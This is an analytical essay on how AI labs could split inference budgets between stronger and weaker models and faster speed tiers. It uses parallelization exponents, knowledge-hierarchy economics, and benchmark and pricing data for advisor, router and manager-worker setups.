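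A more basic problem for this choice is that Whitfill and Wu measured labor by counting employees, so their data show the effect of hiring more people but not of faster thinking. Forethought expects compute to limit the gains from faster or smarter workers less than it limits the gains from more workers, but it has no measurements of faster workers either. A direct test would give the same agents the same chips for experiments and vary only how fast they generate tokens.

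## How many ordinary copies is a more capable researcher worth?

If a lab's chips are always running experiments, more copies or faster ones may add little, but a more capable model can still help by choosing better experiments. GPT-6.2 Astra, the more capable model, costs four times as much per token as GPT-6.2 Sol, so if both write the same amount, one copy of Astra has to be worth at least four copies of Sol to justify its price. To check whether it is, the lab needs to know how many copies of Sol would be as useful as one copy of Astra.

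### Turning a faster pace into a number of copies

It is very hard to say how many average researchers would match a genius. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's model of automated AI research, therefore starts with a small difference in skill. He asks how much faster research would go if every researcher were slightly better, and then how many extra researchers of the original skill would speed it up by the same amount.

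In his illustration, raising everyone's skill by one standard deviation, which takes a median researcher past 84% of the field, makes research 1.5 times as fast. Tripling the number of researchers would do the same. The two numbers imply a parallelization exponent, because 3^λ = 1.5 gives

λ = ln 1.5 / ln 3 = 0.37

In general, if a better model makes research k times as fast with the same number of copies, each of its copies is worth

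k^(1/λ)

ordinary ones. The table applies this formula with three exponents. Forethought uses 0.3 when the number of copies grows but computing power for experiments does not, and 0.6 when both grow together.

| Speedup from better researchers (k) | Copies each is worth, λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.37 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.2 times | 14 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| 4 times | 100 | 43 | 10 |
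| 10 times | 2,200 | 510 | 46 |

A better researcher is worth more copies when λ is low only because extra copies speed up research less. A lab with few chips for experiments could truthfully say that one copy of its best model is worth a hundred of a weaker one, even if the best model makes research only four times as fast.

### What does ten times the training do to the pace of research?

Davidson has made two estimates of k for a model with ten times the effective training compute. Effective training compute counts better training methods as extra computing power, so a developer can increase it by using more chips or by using the same chips more efficiently.

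His first estimate is that research would go about 4 times as fast. It follows from the exchange rate in Forethought's model, where doubling effective training compute is as useful as doubling the number of copies twice. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and Forethought gave more weight to the experiments. At two doublings, ten times the effective compute is worth 10², or 100, times as many copies. With an exponent of 0.3, research would go 100^0.3, or about 4, times as fast. It would go 3.2 times as fast with 1.7 doublings and 5.6 times with 2.5.

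The second estimate starts from a survey in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two versions of their company, one where everyone matched its best researcher and one where everyone matched its median researcher. The median of the eight answers was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first version. Better choice of experiments alone accounted for a factor of 3.25.

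Davidson combined this with an estimate of how far extra training moves a model up the human range. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* suggests that ten times the effective compute improves a model's rank among human professionals about 20-fold, for example from 200th best to 10th best. Forethought assumes that the median technical employee of a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world, so the gap between the median and the best is 1,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, a 20-fold improvement covers 43% of it:

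ln 20 / ln 1,000 = 0.43

k = 6.25^0.43 = 2.2

Davidson originally got only 1.5, because he used 2.5 instead of 6.25. The 2.5 is Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of the gain from replacing a company's actual staff, some of whom are already excellent, with people who are all as good as the best. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a calculation starting from the median researcher needs 6.25, and Davidson corrected his result.

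He noted that the second estimate, combined with his other assumptions, made doubling effective training compute less useful than running twice as many copies, which he thought seemed wrong. With an exponent of 0.3, the original estimate implies this, but the corrected one does not.

| Change | Speedup from a tenfold increase | Speedup from a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Effective training compute, first estimate | 4.0 times | 1.52 times |
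| Effective training compute, second estimate, corrected | 2.2 times | 1.27 times |
| Effective training compute, second estimate, original | 1.5 times | 1.13 times |
| Number of copies | 2.0 times | 1.23 times |

His remark therefore probably predates the correction. But under the corrected estimate, more capability is only slightly better than more copies, and copies would be better again if the exponent were above 0.34.

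### How far apart are the two estimates?

With an exponent of 0.3, increasing k from 2.2 to 4 raises the equivalent number of copies from 14 to 100. The participant who corrected Davidson thought that 4 would still fall within a reasonable margin of error, and a rough calculation supports this. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 90% interval of 1.25 to 5 for their factor of 2.5. Applying the same steps to that interval gives a range of 1.2 to 4.0 for k, even before allowing for any error in the 20-fold improvement in rank.

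Redwood Research also offers a way to measure the gain from training in standard deviations of skill, which gives nearly the same answer. It estimates that ten times the effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations. It places a median employee of an AI company about 1.5 standard deviations above the middle of the wider field and the best few about 4.5 above, a gap of 3. Ten times the compute would then cover 40% of the gap and make research 2.1 times as fast. The same increase in compute would have to add about 2.3 standard deviations to match Davidson's first estimate of a factor of 4.

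The evidence from language models supports the lower figure. GPT-4 used perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored about one standard deviation higher on exams taken by people. Each of OpenAI's early reasoning models was about one standard deviation better than the last at competitive programming and mathematics, and at least one of those steps used about ten times the compute. Redwood Research gets 2 to 6 standard deviations from the correlation between human brain size and IQ, and 2 to 4 from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, but these comparisons are less direct.

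The second estimate could also be too low for a developer that wants only capability. Redwood Research assumes that some of the gain from extra compute goes into copies that run faster and need less compute, and such a developer could put more of that gain into capability.

None of this is strong evidence. Eight friends of the forecasters answered the survey, and they were guessing about hypothetical companies. Exam scores may also be a poor measure of research skill.

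Other calculations have adopted Forethought's rate of two doublings for one, which can make it look better supported than it is. For example, a forum comment on the page *All of deep's Comments + Replies* squares the yearly improvement in algorithms, from 3.5 times to about 12 times, to convert it into an improvement in research labor. This raises the comment's estimate of the returns to software research from 0.9 to 1.8. In Forethought's model, progress speeds up over time if the returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1, so the conversion changes the forecast from slowing progress to accelerating progress. The comment cites Davidson for the rate, so it isn't a second source.

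For a lab that already has both models, the more capable one is the better use of inference compute even at the lower estimate. A dense model trained with ten times the compute usually takes about three times as much compute to run, so it needs to be worth more than about three ordinary copies. At k = 2.2 it is worth 14 copies if experiments are limited, or 3.7 if they grow with the number of copies, though 3.7 is close enough to three that a small error could reverse the result.

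### Can enough weaker researchers solve any problem?

All these calculations assume that some number of weaker researchers could match a stronger one. A commenter on Forethought's model doubted this, arguing that once AI systems are far better than people at research, they may make advances in a month that no number of people working in parallel could make in the same time. For example, someone who had memorized and understood the entire internet would see connections that nobody else could. That person might easily make discoveries that look nearly impossible to everyone else, and we couldn't tell from data on human researchers how many such discoveries exist.

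Go is an example of a gap this large. Redwood Research expects that the best Go program developers could train today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that possibly "no number of earths would suffice". Extra players don't help much in Go, because each move needs good judgment and a committee of weak players may not recognize the right move when a member suggests it.

The number of weak copies a strong one is worth can depend heavily on whether each step of a research project can be checked. Suppose a project takes 50 steps, and a strong model gets each one right 95% of the time and a weak model 80% of the time (all made-up numbers). If only the final result can be checked, the strong model succeeds in about 1 attempt in 13 and the weak one in about 1 in 70,000, so a strong copy is worth about 5,400 weak ones. If every step can be checked and repeated, the strong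 model needs an average of 1.05 attempts per step and the weak one 1.25, so a strong copy is worth only about 1.2 weak ones.

Davidson agrees that perhaps no number of average researchers could match a genius, but replies that one can model research progress without assuming they could. If each standard deviation of skill makes research 1.5 times as fast, 5.7 standard deviations make it 10 times as fast. Tripling the number of copies for each standard deviation gives 510 "copies", but this number is only a unit of measurement.

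He admits that this relies on two unrealistic assumptions, which he hopes roughly cancel out. One is that greater skill can always be converted into a number of copies. The other is that adding copies keeps helping by the same proportion, however many there already are. The second assumption would be absurd for 510 real copies of every researcher, but it is reasonable if the number stands for skill and more skill keeps helping.

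This is a good defense of the method as a way to forecast how much a better model would speed up research. It doesn't help a lab decide whether to replace that model with weaker copies, because the lab would actually have to run those copies. The case where a lab keeps the best of many separate attempts shows how much the two numbers can differ. Suppose both models' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the lab can always identify the best attempt. The table gives the number of attempts the weaker model needs for its expected best score to equal the stronger model's average score.

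| Strong model's lead, in standard deviations of a single model's scores | Weak attempts needed | Estimate from chaining steps of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 440 | 64 |
| 4 | 18,000 | 256 |

The chained estimate is accurate for a small lead but about 70 times too low for a lead of four standard deviations. Even so, the weak model can always catch up in this example with enough attempts, because a normal distribution gives it some chance of reaching any score. If the weak model's performance has a limit, more attempts will not get it past that limit.

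Davidson's forecast still depends on the assumption that each standard deviation of skill speeds up research by the same proportion. The 12 responses to an informal survey implied about the same gain per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top researchers as from the median to the top. That supports the assumption within the human range, where the respondents had some experience.

Above the human range, the gains could be larger or smaller. Davidson finds it plausible that they would be larger, because the most capable researcher in the world has no competition for the ideas only they can find. Redwood Research notes that the best researchers at AI companies are far more productive than the median ones, which suggests that the gains don't shrink immediately above the top of the human range. But it thinks the gains could start to shrink sharply only slightly above that point.

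### Testing strong and weak models at equal cost

Benchmark averages can't show whether a weaker model would catch up with more attempts. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra scored 56% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37%. If Sol had a 37% chance on every task, it would solve 60% of them with two attempts at each, slightly more than Astra solves with one. But if Sol always solved the same 37% of tasks and never solved the others, it would still solve only 37% with a thousand attempts. Sol probably falls somewhere between these two cases, and finding out where requires running it many times on each task.

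Even in the best case for Sol, Astra would solve more tasks on this benchmark at equal cost. If Astra cost 15% more per task, as it did on the coding index as a whole, the price of one Astra attempt would buy 1.15 Sol attempts, which would solve about 41% of the tasks. On DeepSWE, Sol scored higher, so Astra was worth less than one copy of Sol.

Older experiments also found both patterns. In Snell and colleagues' work, extra inference compute could make up for a small model's size on easier mathematics problems, but often not on the hardest ones. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that more compute during play could make up for less compute in training. Games suit this trade because the rules determine who has won and a program can test a move by looking ahead.

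Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* estimates that, for language models, extra inference compute can substitute for training compute only over a limited range unless answers are easy to check. This suggests that, for most AI research, copies of a weaker model can replace a somewhat better model but not one several generations ahead.

A more relevant test would compare researchers on actual AI research and count everything they spend. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, has proposed a way to do this for people and AI agents. The method would estimate how performance improves with total spending on tokens, experiments and human labor, and find the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents. Agents may be more cost-effective for small improvements and people for large ones, in which case no single exchange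 rate between them would apply at every budget.

METR illustrates the method with the contest to train NanoGPT faster. It estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. At OpenAI's prices, $2,500 would buy about 62 million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra or 250 million from GPT-6.2 Sol, ignoring the cost of input tokens and experiments. An agent that found a 1% improvement with fewer tokens would be cheaper than a person, provided its experiments cost no more than the person's.

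The same method could compare Astra with Sol. Researchers would give each model increasingly large budgets and record how much it sped up NanoGPT training. If Sol achieved a given speedup for less money than Astra, the lab should buy Sol for improvements of that size. If Sol's results stopped improving at a speedup that Astra could still beat, no number of copies of Sol would replace Astra beyond that point.

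## How should strong and weak models divide the work?

A lab that can buy both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol can give Sol the tasks that Sol can do and save Astra for the harder ones. But nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard. Human organizations have the same problem, and economists have a standard model of how they deal with it.

### A model of expert help

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano described the knowledge hierarchy, an organization in which less skilled workers handle common problems and pass the ones they can't solve to more skilled colleagues, so experts spend no time on routine work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses a version with two levels. Each worker takes on one problem per period. Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, with every difficulty equally likely. A person with knowledge z can solve any problem up to difficulty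 z, so z is also the share of problems they can solve alone.

Each request for help takes up a fraction h of the expert's period, whether or not the expert knows the answer. A group of n workers sends n × (1 − z) requests, so the expert is fully occupied when

h × n × (1 − z) = 1

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

This n is the expert's span of control. Suppose workers can solve 80% of problems, the expert can solve 95%, and each request takes the expert a tenth of a period. One expert can then serve 50 workers, who solve 47.5 problems per period instead of the 40 they would solve without help. The expert adds 7.5 solved problems per period by helping, compared with 0.95 by working alone. If each request took half a period, the expert could serve only 10 workers and would add 1.5.

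When getting help takes a lot of time, it is better to have workers who need less of it. In a similar two-level model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), the best level of worker knowledge rises in proportion to the time each consultation takes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which applies the span of control to AI agents, points out that sensitive tasks may justify closer oversight at a higher cost.

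### Who asks and who answers?

*Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) extended the model to people who differ in skill and choose whom to work with. In the version that Ide and Talamàs use, the most knowledgeable people become experts, because an expert can apply the same knowledge to many workers' problems. The best experts work with the best workers, who need help less often, so each expert can support a larger team. If each request takes enough of an expert's time, people with intermediate knowledge work alone.

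Easier communication at first benefits experts, who can help more workers. But Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg argue in *The Emergence of Hierarchies* (2006) that it eventually hurts experts, because larger teams increase the demand for workers and so raise workers' wages.

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that all have the same knowledge, and assume that there is far more computing power than human time. The effect depends on whether the AI is as good as the people who were workers or as good as those who were experts:

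- **Worker-level AI** takes over routine work and pushes some human workers into solving harder problems. The most knowledgeable people supervise AI agents. With h at 0.5 and AI that can solve 42.5% of problems, each of them can serve about 3.5 agents.
- **Expert-level AI** answers questions from the least knowledgeable people and pushes some human experts back into routine work. AI that can solve 85% of problems also makes a better worker, so a human expert above it can serve about 13 agents.

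These results assume that the AI can work alone. If it can only give advice, the economy produces less, because some computing power sits idle. The least knowledgeable people are better off, though, since the AI helps them without competing for their work.

A different result from the same paper applies to a lab that uses only AI copies. A firm never gains by using the same AI as both worker and expert, because the expert couldn't solve anything that the worker couldn't. Firms also use only the best AI model unless a weaker one needs much less compute.

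### When does a mixed team beat either model alone?

Suppose a task takes one copy an hour, so it costs $1.80 with Sol and $7.20 with Astra at the standard output prices used earlier. Suppose also that Sol can solve 60% of tasks and Astra 80%, including all those that Sol can solve (made-up numbers). Sol tries every task first and hands Astra exactly the ones it fails. The cost of Astra's help, as a fraction of the cost of using Astra for the whole task, is h. The table shows what $1,000 an hour buys.

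| Team | Astra copies | Sol copies | Tasks solved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra alone | 139 | 0 | 111 |
| Sol alone | 0 | 556 | 333 |
| Mixed, h = 0.1 | 19 | 479 | 383 |
| Mixed, h = 0.25 | 40 | 397 | 317 |
| Mixed, h = 1 (Astra starts again) | 85 | 214 | 171 |

The mixed team always beats Astra alone in this example, but it beats Sol alone only when help is cheap. Let x be the cost of a weak attempt divided by the cost of a strong one, and let z and y be the shares of tasks that the weak and strong models can solve. The mixed team costs less than the strong model alone, for the same results, if

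x < 1 − h(1 − z)

It also solves more tasks per dollar than the weak model alone if

x > h × z(1 − z) / (y − z)

When h is 0.25, the mixed team is the best of the three options if a weak attempt uses between 30% and 90% as much compute as a strong one. Below 30%, the lab gets more from giving the weak model new tasks than from rescuing the ones it failed. Above 90%, using the strong model throughout is best. The second condition gets harder to meet as the weak model approaches the strong one in ability, because there are fewer failures that the strong model can fix.

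The comparison with Sol alone assumes that the lab can replace a failed task with another of equal value, which is often impossible in research. If a project can't continue until someone fixes a particular bug, solving twenty other problems won't let it continue. The lab then needs the strong model's success rate on that task, and only the first condition matters.

When the strong model starts again from scratch, h is 1 and the first condition becomes x < z. A cheap first attempt then saves money only if its success rate is higher than its cost as a fraction of the strong model's cost. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) reports some figures that meet this condition and some that don't. They compare low and maximum effort settings of one model instead of two models, but the arithmetic is the same.

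| Benchmark and model | Low effort | Maximum effort | Low effort first, then maximum on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode Diamond, Claude Fable 5 | 11.5% for $5.35 | 30.9% for $19.00 | $22.17 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 | about 53% for $0.30 | about 61% for $2.23 | $1.35 |

On the coding tasks, trying low effort first would cost more than using maximum effort every time, because the first attempt costs 28% as much and rarely succeeds. On the exam questions, it would save 40% if the lab had a way to identify the wrong answers.

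### Does the weak model know when it has failed?

A worker in Garicano's model always knows when a problem is too hard. A language model can hand in a wrong answer with confidence, or ask for help with a task it has already done correctly. Let d be the share of its failures that the weak model passes on, and f the share of its successes that it passes on unnecessarily. Then

cost per task = x + h × [(1 − z)d + zf]

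share solved = z + d(y − z)

The table applies this to the Sol and Astra example, with Astra starting each task again.

| Who does the work | Failures passed on | Successes passed on | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Cost per extra task solved, compared with Sol alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol alone | – | – | $1.80 | 60% | – |
| Sol, then Astra | 100% | 0% | $4.68 | 80% | $14.40 |
| Sol, then Astra | 50% | 0% | $3.24 | 70% | $14.40 |
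| Sol, then Astra | 50% | 25% | $4.32 | 70% | $25.20 |
| Sol, then Astra | 50% | 50% | $5.40 | 70% | $36.00 |
| Astra alone | – | – | $7.20 | 80% | $27.00 |

False alarms make each rescue more expensive, whereas missed failures only reduce the number of tasks solved. If Sol asks for help at random, the lab would do better to send half the tasks straight to Astra, which would cost $4.50 and also solve 70%. In general, trying the weak model first beats assigning tasks at random only if f/d is below 1 − x/z, which is 0.58 here.

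Weak models seem to consult stronger ones too rarely. An Anthropic tool lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one, the advisor, partway through a task. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, reminding Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, that it hadn't yet consulted the advisor raised its pass rate by about 7 percentage points. The same reminder made no measurable difference to the mid-sized Sonnet and slightly lowered the pass rate of the larger Opus.

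Asking for advice more often doesn't always help, even for the small model. On an internal coding benchmark, instructions that made Haiku consult the advisor before changing any file raised its pass rate by about 7.5 points, but similar instructions lowered its score by about 4 points on a test of finding information online. Scores were also 3 to 4 points lower when executors that would normally have asked at the seventh turn or later got a reminder at the second, perhaps because they asked before they had learned enough about the problem.

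A lab can use a test or a reviewer in place of the model's own judgment. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) proposes starting each piece of work with the cheapest model that might manage it and having the next model up review the result. If the work fails, the model tries again with feedback, and if it fails a second time, the work moves up a level. This limits the damage from overconfidence, but the lab spends compute on a review even when the work is correct.

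### The cost of passing on the context

A worker in a firm can often explain a problem in a minute, but an AI advisor may have to read everything the executor has done. Anthropic's tool sends the advisor the full transcript, and Anthropic charges for reading it at the advisor's price.

*Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Advice typically takes 1,400 to 1,800 tokens, including the advisor's thinking, and a 1,600-token reply would cost 4 cents. Having Opus first read a 100,000-token transcript would add 50 cents. For the same 54 cents, Claude Sonnet 5 could write 54,000 tokens. If doing the whole task with Opus would cost $5, one such consultation makes h about 0.11, and five would raise it to about 0.54.

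Caching can lower this cost, but Anthropic says it pays off only from about the third consultation in a conversation. In Claude Code, its coding product, Anthropic doesn't reuse the advisor's earlier reading. Handing the whole conversation to a different model is also expensive because, as Martin explains, models can't share a cache, so the new model must process the text again. For 100,000 tokens, that would cost about 63 cents on Opus 5, including saving the text to the cache. If Opus 5 had been doing the work from the start, rereading the cached text would cost 5 cents. Martin suggests switching models when the software is about to summarize the conversation, since summarizing destroys most of the cache anyway.

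The other option is to send less. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, the agent in charge may read no more than forty lines of any log and must have the rest summarized. Short reports keep h low, but they can omit important details. Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, describes a bug that the system fixed only because the cheap worker noticed the need for an extra parameter. The expensive manager had planned the fix from reports that didn't mention it.

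### Routers and advisors in practice

The example in which Sol tries first and Astra redoes the failures is a cascade. A router instead chooses a model before any work begins. This avoids a wasted first attempt, but the router has to estimate difficulty from the request alone.

LiteLLM, which develops routing software, compared its own router with sending every request to Claude Opus 5. On 220 prompts from public benchmarks, the router cost 40.4% less and kept 97.1% of the quality. On the 8,399 queries of the RouterArena benchmark, it cost 74.5% less and kept 87.3%.

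A router could achieve savings like these without choosing well. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs a fifth as much per token as Opus 5, so sending half of all requests to Haiku at random would also save about 40%, if both models used the same number of tokens. That would keep 97.1% of the quality if Haiku's answers were on average 94% as good as Opus's. The router's choices improve on random routing only if Haiku is worse than that on the same prompts. The prompts are also mostly short, separate questions, whereas an agent doing research may not discover that a task is hard until hours into it.

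Advisors suit long tasks better because the executor can ask once the difficulty appears. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports two main results:

- On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software problems in nine programming languages, Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task.
- On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts online, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the Opus advisor. Sonnet alone scored about 58%, but Haiku with the advisor cost 85% less, so each correct answer cost about a fifth as much.

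In the first result, adding an expensive model surprisingly lowered the bill. Anthropic explains that good advice can reduce the number of steps in a task. But Sonnet alone used extended thinking, while Sonnet with the advisor had thinking turned off and was given special instructions, so some of the saving may come from less thinking.

### Should the strong model plan or rescue?

Liu tested the opposite arrangement, in which a strong manager directs weak workers. The manager, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read a description of a software bug and sent workers running GPT-5-mini to investigate. It then wrote a plan based on their reports and reviewed the changes they made, but never saw the code files. Liu compared this with four other arrangements on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in Python projects. The last column assumes that the weak model's tokens cost a quarter as much as the strong model's,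 which is the price ratio between Sol and Astra.

| Arrangement | Bugs fixed | Strong tokens per bug | Weak tokens per bug | Cost relative to strong model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong manager, weak workers | 62% | 6,600 | 60,000 | 72% |
| Strong model alone | 60% | 30,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Weak worker, strong reviewer | 53% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 35% |
| Weak model alone | 51% | 0 | 15,000 | 13% |
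| Weak manager, weak workers | 42% | 0 | 75,000 | 63% |

The managed team matched the strong model with about a fifth as many strong tokens, but it used more than twice as many tokens in total. The team is cheaper than the strong model alone only if a weak token costs less than 39% as much as a strong one. Liu estimated the token counts from typical sessions, so this threshold is approximate.

The reviewer added only 2 points, while the full system of investigation, planning and review added 11. Liu concludes that a strong model helps more when it directs the work than when it only checks it. The 42% for the weak manager comes from just 50 bugs, of which the weak model alone fixed 44%. This one-bug difference is too small to support Liu's suggestion that a weak manager does harm. But with a strong manager, the fix rate on the same 50 bugs was 64%, so dividing the work into roles clearly isn't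 enough without a capable manager.

A lab should also compare the managed team with repeated attempts by the weak model. At these prices, one managed attempt costs nearly as much as six by the weak model alone. If the project's tests could identify a correct fix, choosing the best of six attempts might work as well as the managed team, but Liu didn't try this.

Other evidence on which model should lead is mixed. Liu cites work by Khattab and colleagues (2025) in which weak models directing strong ones beat teams of equal models by 31% on some benchmarks. The weaker model is also in charge when it uses Anthropic's advisor. But Anthropic tells executors that the advisor adds most of its value on the first call, before the executor has settled on an approach. An advisor used this way is closer to Liu's planner than to Garicano's expert, who hears about a problem only after a worker has failed.

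Planning may matter so much because a bad plan wastes the work that follows it. In Liu's experiments, weak managers wrote plausible plans that named nonexistent files, and the workers spent several rounds trying to carry them out. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) divides question answering similarly. The main model breaks a question into single facts and decides when it has enough evidence, while search agents only look up the facts.

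Managing is also a separate skill from doing the work. When Liu let the manager read the code, it tended to report that the bug was already fixed. In one early run it created 317 investigation tasks for a single bug. Liu blames training in which one model does a whole job by itself. If so, better training could improve mixed teams at the same prices.

### Where the analogy with a firm breaks down

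Firms employ less skilled workers partly because training everyone to be an expert would be very expensive. But a developer trains a model once and can then run any number of equally capable copies. The only reason to use a weaker model is that its tokens cost less, and running a strong model at low effort may cost no more. With Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, a lab can change the effort setting mid-conversation without losing the cache, so it can save money on easy steps without paying to pass the context to another model.

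Wages in these economic models also depend on how scarce each kind of worker is, whereas one lab's choice between Astra and Sol barely affects their token prices. A firm that hires an expert needs enough workers to keep that expert busy, but a lab that pays by the token can consult Astra once a day and pay nothing in between. The lab can therefore use the span of control to decide how to split its spending, rather than how large a team it needs. In the example with h at 0.1, about 14% of the budget goes to Astra, whether the lab runs 25 copies of Sol or 2,500. A lab with its own chips has less freedom, because a strong model is expensive per token when it serves only a few requests at a time.

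In Garicano's model, knowledge is tacit, so an expert can't write down instructions in advance and has to look at each problem. A strong AI model can often write them down. In one of Martin's tests, Sonnet 5 at low effort answered 88.9% of a set of customer support tickets correctly. Claude then read the failures and added rules to Sonnet's instructions, which raised the score to 98.9% at the same cost of 1 cent per ticket. Opus 5 had needed 2.6 cents per ticket to reach that score. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* makes it a general rule that cheaper models follow a method once a strong model has found it. The lab then pays for the strong model's help once instead of every time. This should work well for repeated chores such as setting up training runs, and much less well for deciding what to investigate next.

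Under the same proposal, the strong model is used where mistakes would cost the most, regardless of the size of the task. In AI research, the expensive mistakes are usually wasted experiments, which can cost far more than tokens, as they did in the campaign by Zhou and colleagues. The strong model can therefore be worth using for a short decision about which run to start, while the weak one can handle a long coding job with good tests.

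## Which split of the budget yields the most research labor?

A lab that pays for Astra, Sol and their faster tiers from one budget has to choose the number of copies, their speed and the model together. The two break-even rules below and the figures calculated from them are original arithmetic, not published results.

### The combined problem

Let k be how many times faster research goes when a better model replaces a weaker one, with the number of copies and their speed unchanged. Then

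progress = k × g × N^λ

where g is the cycle speedup from faster thinking and λ is the parallelization exponent. The effective research labor is N × (k × g)^(1/λ), so whatever maximizes progress also maximizes effective labor. Multiplying the terms assumes that speed helps a strong model by the same proportion as a weak one.

Suppose the lab pays by the token, so that a copy costs nothing while it waits for an experiment. Each research cycle takes the same number of tokens at any speed. A fast copy completes g times as many cycles an hour, so it uses g times as many tokens, and each one costs m times as much. If the better model also costs c times as much per cycle at the same speed, the number of copies falls by a factor of g × m × c. Compared with standard copies of the weaker model,

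relative progress = (k / c^λ) × (g^(1−λ) / m^λ)

The first bracket depends only on the model and the second only on the speed. OpenAI charges the same price multiples for faster speeds on Astra and Sol, so if both models also speed up by the same factor, the lab can choose the model and the speed separately.

### When does extra speed pay?

Faster copies produce more research when g^(1−λ) is greater than m^λ, which means

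λ < ln g / (ln g + ln m)

Speed is worth buying when λ is low, because the lab then loses little by running fewer copies. The table lists the highest λ at which each fast tier yields more research labor than standard speed, assuming each tier runs at its maximum advertised speed.

| Tier | No waiting | 25% of the cycle waiting | 50% waiting | 90% waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast, full launch price | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
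| Claude Fable 5.2 fast, GPT-6.2 Astra Fast | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, in the API | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, in Codex | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

With no waiting, a λ of 0.6 is so close to several of these thresholds that small changes in price or speed can change which split yields the most labor. Vercel measured a lower speed for GPT-6 Astra's fast tier, about 1.6 times standard, and at that speed the threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.39.

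Time spent waiting for experiments quickly lowers the thresholds. If experiments take half the cycle, Fable's fast mode increases research labor only when λ is below 0.34. The threshold may be even lower for a lab with its own chips, because chips reserved for a waiting copy may sit idle. If they do, the number of copies falls by the full factor of s × m, and the condition becomes λ < ln g / (ln s + ln m), or 0.22 in the same example.

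When there is no waiting, this rule is equivalent to the earlier rule for how much a buyer values speed. A lab whose research scales as N^λ values each token in proportion to speed raised to the power (1 − λ)/λ. That power is 0.67 when λ is 0.6 and 2.3 when λ is 0.3. Erdil's estimate of 3 for the 2024 market would correspond to a λ of 0.25.

### The $1,000 example at different speeds

The table applies the formula to $1,000 an hour spent on GPT-6.2 Astra. It counts only output tokens and measures progress relative to standard copies with the same waiting share.

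| Speed | Copies, no waiting | Progress if λ = 0.6 | Progress if λ = 0.3 | Copies, half waiting | Progress if λ = 0.6 | Progress if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 139 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 278 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fast | 28 | 0.95 | 1.54 | 97 | 0.76 | 1.04 |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February | 8 | 1.06 | 2.52 | 54 | 0.64 | 1.05 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March | 4 | 0.70 | 2.05 | 27 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

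When λ is 0.6 and the copies never wait, 28 fast copies do the work of 128 standard researchers, and the standard copies do the work of 139. The choice matters much more when λ is 0.3, and eight Ultrafast copies then make research 2.5 times as fast. But if the copies spend half their time waiting, almost all of that gain disappears.

### The best speed, and why it is often at one end

If a provider offered every speed, the lab should keep buying speed until

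percentage rise in price from 1% more speed = θ × (1 − λ) / λ

Here θ is the share of the current cycle that the copy still spends thinking. It equals (1 − w) / (ws + 1 − w), so it shrinks as the copy gets faster. With no waiting and a λ of 0.6, the lab should stop buying speed once another 1% raises the price per token by 0.67%. If half the standard cycle is waiting, even the first 1% of extra speed justifies only a 0.33% higher price per token.

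The best choice is often the slowest or fastest speed on offer. If each 1% increase in speed raised the price by the same percentage and there were no waiting, the first increase would be as good a purchase as the last, so the lab should buy as much extra speed as it can or none. A middle speed can be best if the price rises more steeply at high speeds, or if waiting makes each further increase less useful.

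At OpenAI's list prices and with no waiting, a lab that runs GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of February should buy Ultrafast if λ is below 0.62 and standard speed otherwise. From March, Ultrafast is best if λ is below 0.44, Fast if it is between 0.44 and 0.57, and standard speed if it is higher.

Extra speed is harder to justify at the hardware costs that SemiAnalysis published for DeepSeek R1. Going from 95 to 167 tokens per second is worth the cost only if λ is below 0.37, and going from 167 to 240 is worth it only if λ is below 0.19. A lab that runs its own chips close to these speeds should therefore buy less speed than OpenAI's price list suggests.

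A small budget also limits how many copies a project can give up for speed. From March, one Ultrafast copy of Astra that works without waiting will cost $259 an hour, so a project with less than that to spend per hour can't keep even one copy constantly busy.

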